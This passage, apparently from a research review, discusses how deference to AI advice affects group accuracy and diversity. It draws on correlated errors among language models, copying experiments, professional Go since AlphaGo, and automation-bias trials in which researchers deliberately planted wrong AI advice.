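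The effective number of judges does not reveal the problem. When 40% defer, the average correlation between two people's answers is only about 0.05, which corresponds to 21 judges. A majority of 21 independent people, each right 80% of the time, would be correct 99.9% of the time, but the majority in this group is correct 95% of the time. The formula for the effective number describes the spread of an average, whereas a majority vote fails when many people make the same mistake on the same question.

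Whether the loss matters depends on how people use their answers. If everyone acts alone, for example when deciding how much medicine to take, only individual accuracy counts and everyone does best by deferring. The loss matters when a group pools opinions, as juries, committees and reviewers of scientific papers do.

Pooling would still work if somebody knew who had deferred. In a group of 1,000 where 900 repeat the AI's answer, the other 100 could be counted separately, and their majority would almost always be right. Goldman argues more generally that a smaller group can deserve more weight than a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. This also suggests that not everyone has to judge alone. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, accepts that inquiry is social but argues that thinking for oneself is still the right ideal for experts.

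### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The 29% threshold assumes a large group, two possible answers, a simple majority, equally difficult questions and independent errors. In a group of about 100, the majority would correct only around nine in ten of the AI's mistakes even if just 20% defer. If there are many possible answers and independent people's errors are scattered among them, the right answer needs only more votes than the AI's wrong one, which raises the threshold to about 41%.

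When people tend to make the same mistakes, deferring to an AI can make the majority more accurate rather than less. Suppose one question in ten is misleading, so that only 25% of people judging alone get it right, while 75% get each of the others right. People are still right 70% of the time on average, but the majority in a large group gets every misleading question wrong and is right only 90% of the time. If more than a third of the group defers to the AI, the majority's answer always matches the AI's, and its accuracy rises to the AI's 95%.

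Heavy deference lowers a group's accuracy only if the majority vote of people judging alone would have been more accurate than the AI. If one question in fifty were misleading, that vote would be right 98% of the time, and deference would reduce its accuracy to 95%. An AI trained on human writing may also go wrong on the same questions that mislead people, in which case even a group that rarely deferred could not correct it by voting.

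### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

People who consult several AI models might regain some independence. If three models were each right 95% of the time and made unrelated errors, the majority answer would be right 99.3% of the time.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often language models make the same errors on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

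Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably also agree on them more often than chance. Errors in the answer key could make models seem to share a mistake when they all gave the right answer. The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question.

The similarity between models has practical effects. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. They also simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. Around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were unrelated. Every employer used the same job description, so some of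 those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

A more recent test found even closer agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the paper goes too far in concluding from this that the models collectively know the answer. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

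Models can also resemble one another on questions with no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time." When plotted, most responses fell into two clusters, a large one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. Across a set of open-ended prompts, the 50 most similar responses came from about eight models on average.

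*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this picture. Its analysis of the original responses and new ones found one dominant image and many rarer ones instead of two clusters. The original paper treated responses as converging if their similarity score exceeded 0.8, but 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also passed this threshold. Changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied. The reanalysis does not settle whether the hivemind is real, so the evidence for shared errors on factual questions is stronger than the evidence for shared ideas.

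### Uniform advice in a simulated scientific community

Variety in how scientists work is useful even before anyone compares answers, because teams that work differently explore different possibilities. An epistemic monoculture is a community whose members all investigate things in the same way. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates what happens to variety when scientists use AI.

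Each of 100 research teams makes 20 yes-or-no decisions about its methods. The AI can advise on ten of them. For a team developing a drug, these might concern data analysis and chemical predictions, while the other ten might concern animal studies and how patients will take the drug. How well each decision works depends on several of the others. In a typical run, a team has a 10% chance in each round of copying all 20 decisions from its most successful neighbour. Otherwise it either asks the AI or tries changing one decision within its own expertise. It keeps a change only if its results improve.

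In the first set of simulations, the AI recommended the current best team's ten computational decisions to everybody. This reduced the diversity of methods by 25% on average. The effect on results depended mainly on how separable the two halves of the problem were, measured by the share of dependencies that lay within each half. When this share was at least 80%, low or moderate use of the AI reliably improved the community's final results. At 70% or below, the AI helped very little at best, and heavy use did harm.

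The AI's effect also depended on the teams' expertise. Communities whose teams could each explore only five of the 20 decisions kept a small gain from the AI. When teams could explore 15, early gains often turned into losses, because the AI drew them towards one good solution before they had found better ones. Where the halves were closely connected, teams also wasted rounds on advice that suited the leading team's circumstances but not their own.

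Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. Recommending the methods of a team chosen at random from the top tenth helped only when the problem was easy to separate into parts. Tailored advice worked much more widely. For each team, the AI identified the one computational decision that would help most to change, given everything else the team was doing. This improved results even where uniform advice failed, and it preserved or slightly increased diversity when teams used it sparingly. The gains were larger when teams focused their own exploration on decisions the AI could not advise on.

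The tailored AI had a large advantage because it had perfect information about each team's methods and could predict the result of a change nobody had tried. It was learning directly from the simulated world, as Rogers' individual learners do, rather than passing on what other teams had found. A version that sometimes made mistakes performed slightly worse but showed the same general pattern.

The simulation probably understates the harm from bad advice. Its teams recognise at once whether a recommendation improves their results, so bad advice wastes a round but never misleads them. Real researchers often ask for help with methods they can't assess themselves, and may discover a mistake only after other work depends on it.

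## Laboratory populations that copy people or machines

The models described so far make assumptions about how people decide when and whom to copy. In several experiments, researchers instead put real people in small populations, paid them for being right, and recorded what they did.

### Paying to find a rabbit

Kameda and Nakanishi tested Rogers' prediction on 300 students at Hokkaido University. In each of 60 rounds, a student guessed which of two nests held a rabbit and earned 30 yen for a correct guess. The rabbit changed nests in 20% of rounds. A student could pay 15 yen for a computerised search, but someone who relied on it alone would be right about 67% of the time.

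Some students played alone, and others played in groups of six, where they could see for free what three randomly chosen members had guessed in the previous round. Nobody was told directly where the rabbit had been, but a summary of earnings appeared every five rounds. The researchers also ran both the solo and group versions with free searches.

| Price of a search | Played | Mean earnings (yen) | Correct guesses out of 60 |
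|---|---|---|---|
| 15 yen | In a group | 877.5 | 36.4 |
| 15 yen | Alone | 841.4 | 37.2 |
| Free | In a group | 1,263.8 | 42.1 |
| Free | Alone | 1,210.7 | 40.4 |

When searches cost 15 yen, group members left some of the searching to others, as Rogers' model predicts. The earnings imply that they bought about 14 searches each, compared with 18 for students who played alone. This saved each member 60 yen, and they lost only 24 yen through less accurate guesses. Within groups, some members did more of the searching while others mostly copied.

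Across both prices combined, students in groups earned significantly more than those who played alone, but they were not significantly more accurate. Copying raised payoffs and left knowledge about the same, whereas Rogers' model predicts equal payoffs and less knowledge.

Kameda and Nakanishi attribute the difference to how individual learners use other people's guesses. Rogers' learners ignore everybody else, but a student who paid for a search could still see what others had guessed and follow them if the search result was unclear. Copying can therefore help the people who investigate as well as those who don't. Seeing three guesses instead of one would not by itself change Rogers' result, because it makes copiers more accurate without changing what his learners earn.

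Their computer simulations support this explanation. Simulated agents that could copy others when their own information was weak did better on average than agents that could not copy, across a wide range of search costs and rates of change. The advantage disappeared when searches were perfectly accurate, as they are in Rogers' model.

The experiment is a weaker test of Rogers' model than it seems, because searches cost more than they were worth, whereas learning in the model always has a net benefit. A student who never searched and guessed at random could expect 900 yen, more than the average in either paid condition. For students who played alone, each search led to about 0.4 extra correct guesses, worth 12 yen, but cost 15 yen. Copying therefore helped partly by discouraging students from buying searches that lost them money on average.

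### Other people's choices as a check on one's own

Students in the rabbit game could learn something from their group because other members might have searched. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copying would still help without this benefit. Participants had to work out whether an urn held six red balls and four green ones or the reverse. In each of 20 rounds, all eight members of a group guessed the majority colour, and each then saw a ball drawn at random from the urn and put back. In one version, everybody could see all the draws. In another, they could also see one another's guesses, which added no information about the urn because everyone had already seen the draws those guesses were based on.

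Accuracy was still about five percentage points higher when participants could see others' guesses, but the standard error was 2.8 points, so the overall gain could be due to chance. The gain was clearest when the numbers of red and green balls were close. In those cases, participants chose the colour the evidence favoured 79% of the time if they could see others' guesses and 73% if they could not. When one colour was well ahead, they paid little attention to others' guesses.

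Agranov and colleagues suggest that participants benefited from others' work weighing the evidence. People make mistakes when they tally dozens of draws. Somebody else's guess is a useful check if that person makes different mistakes, but only while enough people look at the balls.

Other versions of the experiment hid the other members' draws. Seeing their guesses then raised accuracy by about eight points over seeing nothing from them, and seeing their draws instead of their guesses raised it by about another eight. Groups of eight were no more accurate than groups of four when members saw only guesses, but they were more accurate when members also saw each other's draws.

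The comparison has a practical flaw. Agranov and colleagues ran the version without visible guesses entirely online, after the pandemic closed their laboratory, but ran half the sessions of the other version in person. They found no significant difference between the online and in-person sessions.

### A strategy that people rarely find

Neither of these experiments included a machine. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could learn a strategy from machines and preserve it after the machines were removed. They recruited 1,155 people online to play a game in which the obvious strategy is not the best one.

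A player moves through a network of 12 points joined by links. Each link adds or subtracts points, and the player can see only the links that lead out of the current position. Most people look for two points joined by a link worth 200 and go back and forth between them, which yields at most 2,000 over ten moves. A better strategy is to accept a loss of 50 on each of the first three moves, because this leads to a part of the network where a move can be worth 400. Seven such moves bring the total to

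7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

People strongly avoided the early losses. In practice games they took a path without losses 1,785 times, whereas random players in the same position would have done so 51 times. Participants who had six practice games became more cautious as they played. One wrote, "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all."

The machine players were small neural networks that learned by trial and error. Like the simulated AIs that investigate the world, they learned from the game itself and not from people. Each trained on 1,000 of the game's networks in about five minutes, enough time for a person to play six. The machines also began with the obvious strategy, but with more practice they found the better one.

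Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three players in the first generation were machines, and all players in later generations were human. The other 15 had only human players.

From the second generation on, participants saw the average scores of five randomly chosen players from the generation before and picked one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. They watched the chosen player solve a network, repeated the same moves, then tried to solve the network without help and compared the results. After doing this with four networks, they solved four new ones on their own, and the next generation could learn from recordings of these solutions. The networks kept changing, so participants had to learn a general strategy instead of a list of moves.

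### What survived after the machines left

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy. That person was in the fourth generation, and four people in the fifth learned the strategy from them.

In all 15 mixed populations, at least one person in the second generation learned the strategy. The strategy persisted through every later generation in nine populations and died out in the other six. Nearly 87% of participants chose to learn from the highest scorer they could see, which in the second generation was usually a machine. By the last generation, every participant in the mixed populations had a chain of teachers that led back to a machine.

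The test for whether the strategy persisted was lenient. Brinkmann and colleagues counted a generation as having the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so one player in eight was enough. Average scores better reflect how the whole population did. In the second generation, people in mixed populations averaged about 1,890 points and those in human-only populations about 1,480. By the fifth generation, the averages were about 1,810 and 1,590. People in the mixed populations were still doing clearly better, but the gap had shrunk from 405 points to 229.

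The six losses probably happened because participants saw the strategy but failed to master it. If only one of eight players has the strategy, each player in the next generation has a five in eight chance of seeing that player among the candidates. On average, five of the eight could then choose to learn from the best player, but all five might fail to reproduce the strategy. Henrich's explanation of how Tasmanians might have lost difficult skills relies on the same mechanism, and the laboratory populations were far smaller.

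Many participants also understood what they had learned. When asked to describe their approach in writing, between 30% and 50% of each later generation in the mixed populations mentioned accepting losses on purpose. One began, "Take a loss for the first three moves." Only 3% had mentioned it before they had a teacher. In the human-only populations, almost nobody described it at any stage. The next generation did not see these descriptions, so each participant had to work out the idea from watching and practising.

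The percentages are approximate because some people may have used the strategy without being able to explain it, and seven first-generation participants in the human-only populations seemed to describe it but did not use it. Still, unlike the copiers in Rogers' model, who know only what to do, many of these participants also knew why and could apply the idea to networks they had never seen.

### Three conditions for a lasting change

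Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery can permanently change human practice if it is hard for people to find on their own, easy enough for them to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they already do.

Brinkmann and colleagues had trouble designing a game that met the first two conditions at once. In early trials, participants did not find the best strategy, but they could not learn it either. Even after written instructions, only four out of ten could carry it out or describe it. When the researchers simplified the game, most people learned the strategy, but some discovered it unaided. They eventually hid the parts of the network a player had not reached, and removed networks in which accepting losses did not pay. In the last trial before the main experiment, 9 of 20 participants copied the strategy without error. The experiment therefore shows that people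 can take over a machine's discovery and preserve it, but not how often discoveries by real AI systems would meet the conditions for this. Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge that the range of such conditions may be fairly narrow.

AlphaFold is their example of a discovery that people have not absorbed. Biologists use its predictions, but this has not given them a new intuition for how proteins fold, so they would need the system again for the next protein.

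The third condition matters because people have to know whom to copy. Brinkmann and colleagues also simulated 20 generations of agents, with machines present only in the first. When scores were a less reliable guide to who had the better strategy, difficult strategies were more likely to die out. When machines were present in every generation, it mattered much less whether agents chose good teachers, since they could always learn from a machine again. A population with permanent access to a machine might therefore seem to have mastered a strategy that it could not preserve without the machine.

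The advantage was easy to see in the experiment because every candidate teacher came with an average score, which advice about a pension does not have.

### How the game differs from asking an AI for advice

Each generation was a single session, which half of the participants finished in less than 14 minutes. That is too short to show whether people would remember a strategy months later or stop practising it once they had other things to do.

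The best strategy also stayed the same throughout, so copied information never went out of date, and outdated information is what causes the trouble in Rogers' model. If the networks had changed so that early losses no longer led to large gains, participants would have seen from their falling scores that the old strategy had stopped working. But the machines were gone by then, and a population of eight would probably not have found the new best strategy if it was as hard to find as the old one. Kameda and Nakanishi's experiment had a changing environment but no machines, so neither it nor Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment tested copying from machines in a changing environment, the combination that matters most for AI advice.

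Perhaps the most important difference is that participants practiced the solutions. They watched each one, repeated it and then tried the problem themselves, knowing they would soon have to play without help. Someone who asks a chatbot usually receives a finished answer and can ask again the next time. If participants could have asked a machine for the right move at every step, they might have scored 2,650 in every game without learning why those moves worked. The experiment is therefore good evidence about learning from a machine's example, but provides little evidence about having a machine do the work.

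### Professional Go since AlphaGo

The board game Go provides a longer record, and Brinkmann and colleagues treat it as a rare real example of people learning strategies from a machine. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol with moves that surprised experts. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, it used KataGo, another superhuman program, to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move.

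The quality of professional Go play changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then clearly improved. Players also began to depart from familiar sequences earlier in the game, and these new moves improved more than other moves did.

The professionals seem to have learned something more general than which moves the programs played. Shin and colleagues tested for memorisation in several ways, and it can't easily explain any of the results. Around 60% of the professionals' moves differed from the program's choice, and these moves had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and by that point nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has played before. Players also responded better after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred moves.

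*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) reports another sign that human players are not just imitating AI. Humans often place stones next to their opponent's early in the game, especially since 2016, while AI programs tend to avoid doing so.

The effect on openings is less certain. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of AI discoveries, top players now study the corner patterns of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, as new standards. But Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined more than four centuries of professional games, and *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review of research on creativity in groups of people and AI, describes the disruption as modest and short-lived against that history. The variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was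 already declining before superhuman AI appeared.

These findings are compatible because players can choose better moves without using a wider variety of openings. The abrupt improvement after 2016 makes AI a likely cause, but there is no comparison group because every professional gained access at about the same time. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner in every game, and players may not ask a program for help during serious matches. Professionals therefore have a strong reason to understand what the program does, which most people who ask an AI for advice lack.

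### Better results with less variety

In Brinkmann and colleagues' game, everyone benefited from converging on the same strategy. When the best answer is unknown, a group also needs variety, as the simulated research teams did. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a word-guessing game. Players looked for a hidden word, such as "compass", and each guess was scored on how close it was in meaning. A game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and the player saw the best guess so far at the start of each round.

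In human groups, a different person played each round. In AI groups, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2025, played every round. In mixed groups, either a person or the AI played, chosen at random. Other participants played all ten rounds alone.

The mixed groups did best, with an average top score of 88 per round, compared with 65 for the AI groups. Human groups scored in between and did better than people who played alone, so building on other people's best guesses helped. The human groups caught up with the mixed groups by the last two rounds, so adding AI to a human group mainly helped it improve faster.

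This speed came with less variety in the mixed groups. On average, 58% of the words guessed in a mixed game were distinct, less than in human groups but more than the 37% in AI groups. People who played alone had the most variety, at 86%, but did worse than human groups. Neither more nor less variety always led to better results.

The AI nearly always guessed words similar to the best guess so far, even when that guess was poor. People were more willing to try something unrelated when they had a poor starting point. In mixed groups, individual people did about as well as in human groups, while the AI did much better than it had among copies of itself, probably because people led it to more promising words. Making the AI's choices more random increased variety but did not improve scores. Combining Gemini with GPT-5.1, a model from a different company, raised the average to 73, still well below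 the mixed human and AI groups.

A score for similarity of meaning is a narrow measure of creativity, so several of the same researchers turned to short stories, which people can judge for themselves. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided the work into planning, writing, and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or a fresh copy of an AI at each step. Readers rated the AI's stories as more creative, at 5.1 out of 7 compared with 4.4 for the human ones. But the stories the AI wrote from the same prompt were much more alike than those people wrote. On a scale where 0 means identical in meaning, the AI's stories differed by an average of 0.19, and the human stories by 0.53.

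The researchers then gave people one role in a process that the AI otherwise handled. The stories became more varied whether people did the planning or the revising. Readers still found the stories as creative as the AI's own when people did the planning, but ratings fell when people did the revising. The AI was GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations old, so newer models might produce more varied stories on their own.

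## Experiments on when people follow AI advice and when they check it

Critical social learners, who copy first and investigate only if copying fails, do well in the models because they recognise every wrong answer. People who use AI advice have to judge whether an answer is wrong before they know the right one. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly by giving them advice that is deliberately wrong some of the time.

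### Two rates that overall agreement conceals

How well a person uses advice depends on how often they follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice and over-reliance as accepting wrong advice. A person who could always tell correct advice from wrong would follow all of the correct advice and none of the wrong advice. If they follow both at the same rate, they aren't telling them apart at all.

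Suppose that an AI is right with probability a, and that a person follows a share C of its correct advice and a share W of its wrong advice. Whenever they don't follow it, they decide alone and are right with probability h. Their overall accuracy is then

a[C + (1 − C)h] + (1 − a)(1 − W)h.

The table uses an AI that is right 90% of the time and people who are right 70% of the time alone.

| Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Person's accuracy |
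|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 93.5% | 90% |
| 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 93% |
| 100% | 35% | 93.5% | 95% |

The person in the top row does no better than the AI alone. Following wrong advice half as often adds about three percentage points. The person in the bottom row follows as much advice overall as the one in the top row but makes about half as many mistakes, so we can learn little from a single figure for agreement with the AI.

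As the AI improves, rejecting correct advice lowers people's accuracy more. If the AI were right 99% of the time, someone who followed 95% of its correct advice and none of its wrong advice would be right 98.2% of the time, so they would do better to accept all its advice.

Researchers can't see why somebody gave an answer, so they often count any final answer that matches the AI's as following it. By this measure, anyone who doesn't follow correct advice is wrong by definition, and the person in the top row could be right at most 87.5% of the time. The person may also have given the matching answer without the advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants therefore answered each question before and after seeing the advice.

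### Early evidence from cockpits and clinics

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system when it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Researchers first described it in aviation, where autopilots made some crews less attentive, and soon found examples in medicine. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

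*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%.

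In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Most of those experiments used systems that gave a label or a number, whereas a chatbot also gives reasons and answers objections.

### Puzzles with a faulty assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They tested for it with seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

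In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the model give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants who could consult the model did so on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

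People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who could consult the AI solved 71% when it was correct and 32% when it was wrong. They were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), although about half the advice was wrong.

The 80% figure overstates the harm, because more than half of the people without AI also got the puzzles wrong, many presumably with the same tempting answer. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 points on average among everyone who could ask for it. If it affected only the 53% who did ask, their accuracy fell by about 27 points. On that estimate, about a third of the people who followed the wrong advice would have been right without it. Across correct and wrong advice combined, people with the AI solved 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without it.

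Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, which had 1,372 participants, people who consulted a faulty assistant followed it 73% of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle in 20% of cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7%. Participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and those who did better on a reasoning test were less likely to.

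### Doctors given faulty diagnoses

Doctors' training and professional experience might protect them from following bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

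Doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some faulty advice scored 73.3%. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14 percentage points for reasoning and 18 for the preferred diagnosis.

The trial did not report how often doctors followed correct or wrong advice, but its results put a rough upper limit on how often they followed wrong advice. Three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups. If the groups did equally well on those patients, the whole difference in accuracy came from the other three, and the doctors who received faulty advice still diagnosed between 54% and 62% of them correctly. That would mean they followed wrong advice in fewer than half of these cases, a much lower rate than in the puzzle experiments.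 The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether an assistant that is wrong half the time is worse than none.

### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong.

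In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult the AI declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect was just as large when the AI's answer appeared automatically, without participants asking for it. In an experiment with 812 people, the share of correct answers fell from 28% without AI to 10% with it, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76.

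Relying on the AI may have been reasonable, since newer models got many of the same questions right and participants had little reason to expect an AI that was nearly always wrong. But in a population that learns by copying, someone who repeats the AI's wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know" becomes another source of that error.

### The time people expect to save

In the models, people copy because it saves time or effort, and they return to learning when copying is no longer worthwhile. To do this, they need to know roughly how much they are saving. Yu, Cheng and colleagues tested whether people know this in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (May 2026), with 1,237 participants. Of these, 401 predicted how long 24 short tasks would take, and 836 did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o. The tasks ranged from naming an Olympic medallist to summarising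 an article.

Participants expected the AI to save 68.5 seconds per task. Completion times with and without it did not differ significantly overall, although the AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. Participants accurately predicted how long they would take alone, but underestimated how long they would take with the AI by almost a minute. The model answered in about three seconds, so most of the time went into writing requests and reading replies, and a faster model would make little difference.

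The AI did reduce mental effort, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake this for saving time. Someone who asks a chatbot to avoid thinking as hard may therefore be getting what they want. The study included only correct, careful answers, so it shows what people gain when all goes well, but not how often they follow AI advice.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports further experiments by the same researchers, with 2,691 people. Participants used AI on 47% of tasks, whereas a separate group had predicted 33%. Some asked it to add 27 and 56. People assigned to do two tasks with AI then chose it for 44.5% of easy tasks, while those who had started alone chose it for 27.7%. The group that started with AI also came to overestimate its time savings more. In the models, experience corrects excessive copying, but in these experiments, experience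 with AI led people to use it more, at least within a single session.

### Good advice that people ignore

People can lose as much by under-using AI advice as by over-using it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors trained in family, internal or emergency medicine. Doctors who could use a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access missed most of the possible gain. Later research summarised in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that doctors may benefit more when they are trained to use AI.

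People can miss out on good advice by not asking for it. Shaw and Nave's participants did not consult the assistant on nearly half the puzzles. If they had behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would have solved only about 67% of the puzzles. Expertise can also lead people to reject good advice. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, cites research in which people with long experience in a field trusted AI too little.

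People also tend to ignore unexplained advice when they already feel sure of their answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five that they had answered confidently. Some students discussed each question with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Others saw only a one-line message stating an answer.

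Among students who disagreed with the advice and never learned the right answers, 25% changed their minds after the bare message when the advice was correct, and 32% did when it was wrong. After a conversation, the figures were 81% for correct advice and 48% for wrong advice. Hearing an argument therefore made students more likely to accept both correct and wrong advice, but it also helped them tell the two apart.

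### Judging before seeing the advice

A person who decides first has something to compare with the AI's answer, and disagreement is a useful warning of error. But everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered first, and many still deferred to the AI. On the last question, students were on average 95% sure of a correct answer, and the AI always argued against it. Of those who talked with the AI, 42% switched to the wrong answer. No group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much deciding first helped.

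A related remedy is to slow people down. An experiment with about 200 people, described in Communications of the ACM, tested obstacles such as checklists and timers. When the simulated AI was wrong, people did better with these obstacles than with explanations of its advice. However, they disliked the obstacles, and those who benefited most already tended to think carefully.

Deciding first also takes much of the effort that the AI was meant to save, so it makes more sense for a diagnosis than for a spelling check.

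### Incentives and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. This group followed 58% of wrong advice, compared with 80% in the control group, and 92% of correct advice, compared with 88%. This is the clearest improvement in both rates, though the design can't separate the effect of the incentives from that of the feedback. Wrong advice still lowered the group's accuracy, from 64% of puzzles solved without AI to 46%.

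Financial incentives alone seem to help less. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants ten cents for each correct answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one. In the experiment with 812 people, this raised the share of correct answers among those with AI from 10% to 17%, still well below the 28% among participants with neither AI nor the incentive.

Jones and colleagues tested feedback separately. The AI gave either four correct answers or four wrong ones, then argued for a wrong answer on the last question. The table shows how many students gave up their own correct answer.

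| Form of advice | Feedback on earlier answers | After four correct answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, students did not reliably distinguish an AI that had always been right from one that had always been wrong. With feedback they did, but when the AI gave wrong advice after being right four times, it misled 67% of the students who had received feedback, compared with 38% of those who had not.

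This matters because AI systems in everyday use are right far more often than the ones in most of these experiments. Feedback on a mostly accurate system will usually encourage trust, so people may follow its rare mistakes even more readily. Feedback also requires someone to know the right answer soon afterwards, which is possible in training exercises but not for most questions people ask a chatbot.

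In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave a language model and human advisers the same instructions to persuade people. On the last question, the model persuaded people 78% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood. Human advisers succeeded 65% and 33% of the time, respectively. The drop was larger for human advisers (32 percentage points versus 15), but that difference could be due to chance.

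### Warnings, explanations and sources

An adviser could also indicate how likely each answer is to be right. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI. The doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating of the advice with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

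Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The method requires three more models to assess every case. It may also work less well outside the trial, because the researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect a planted error more easily than a mistake they would have made themselves. Language models often make the same mistakes, and a green light on a shared mistake could make a doctor more likely to accept it.

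Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people judge AI advice. *Communications of the ACM* cites a 2021 study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. But in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases, explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped doctors find and correct the model's errors. Explanations may mainly help people who know enough to spot flaws in them.

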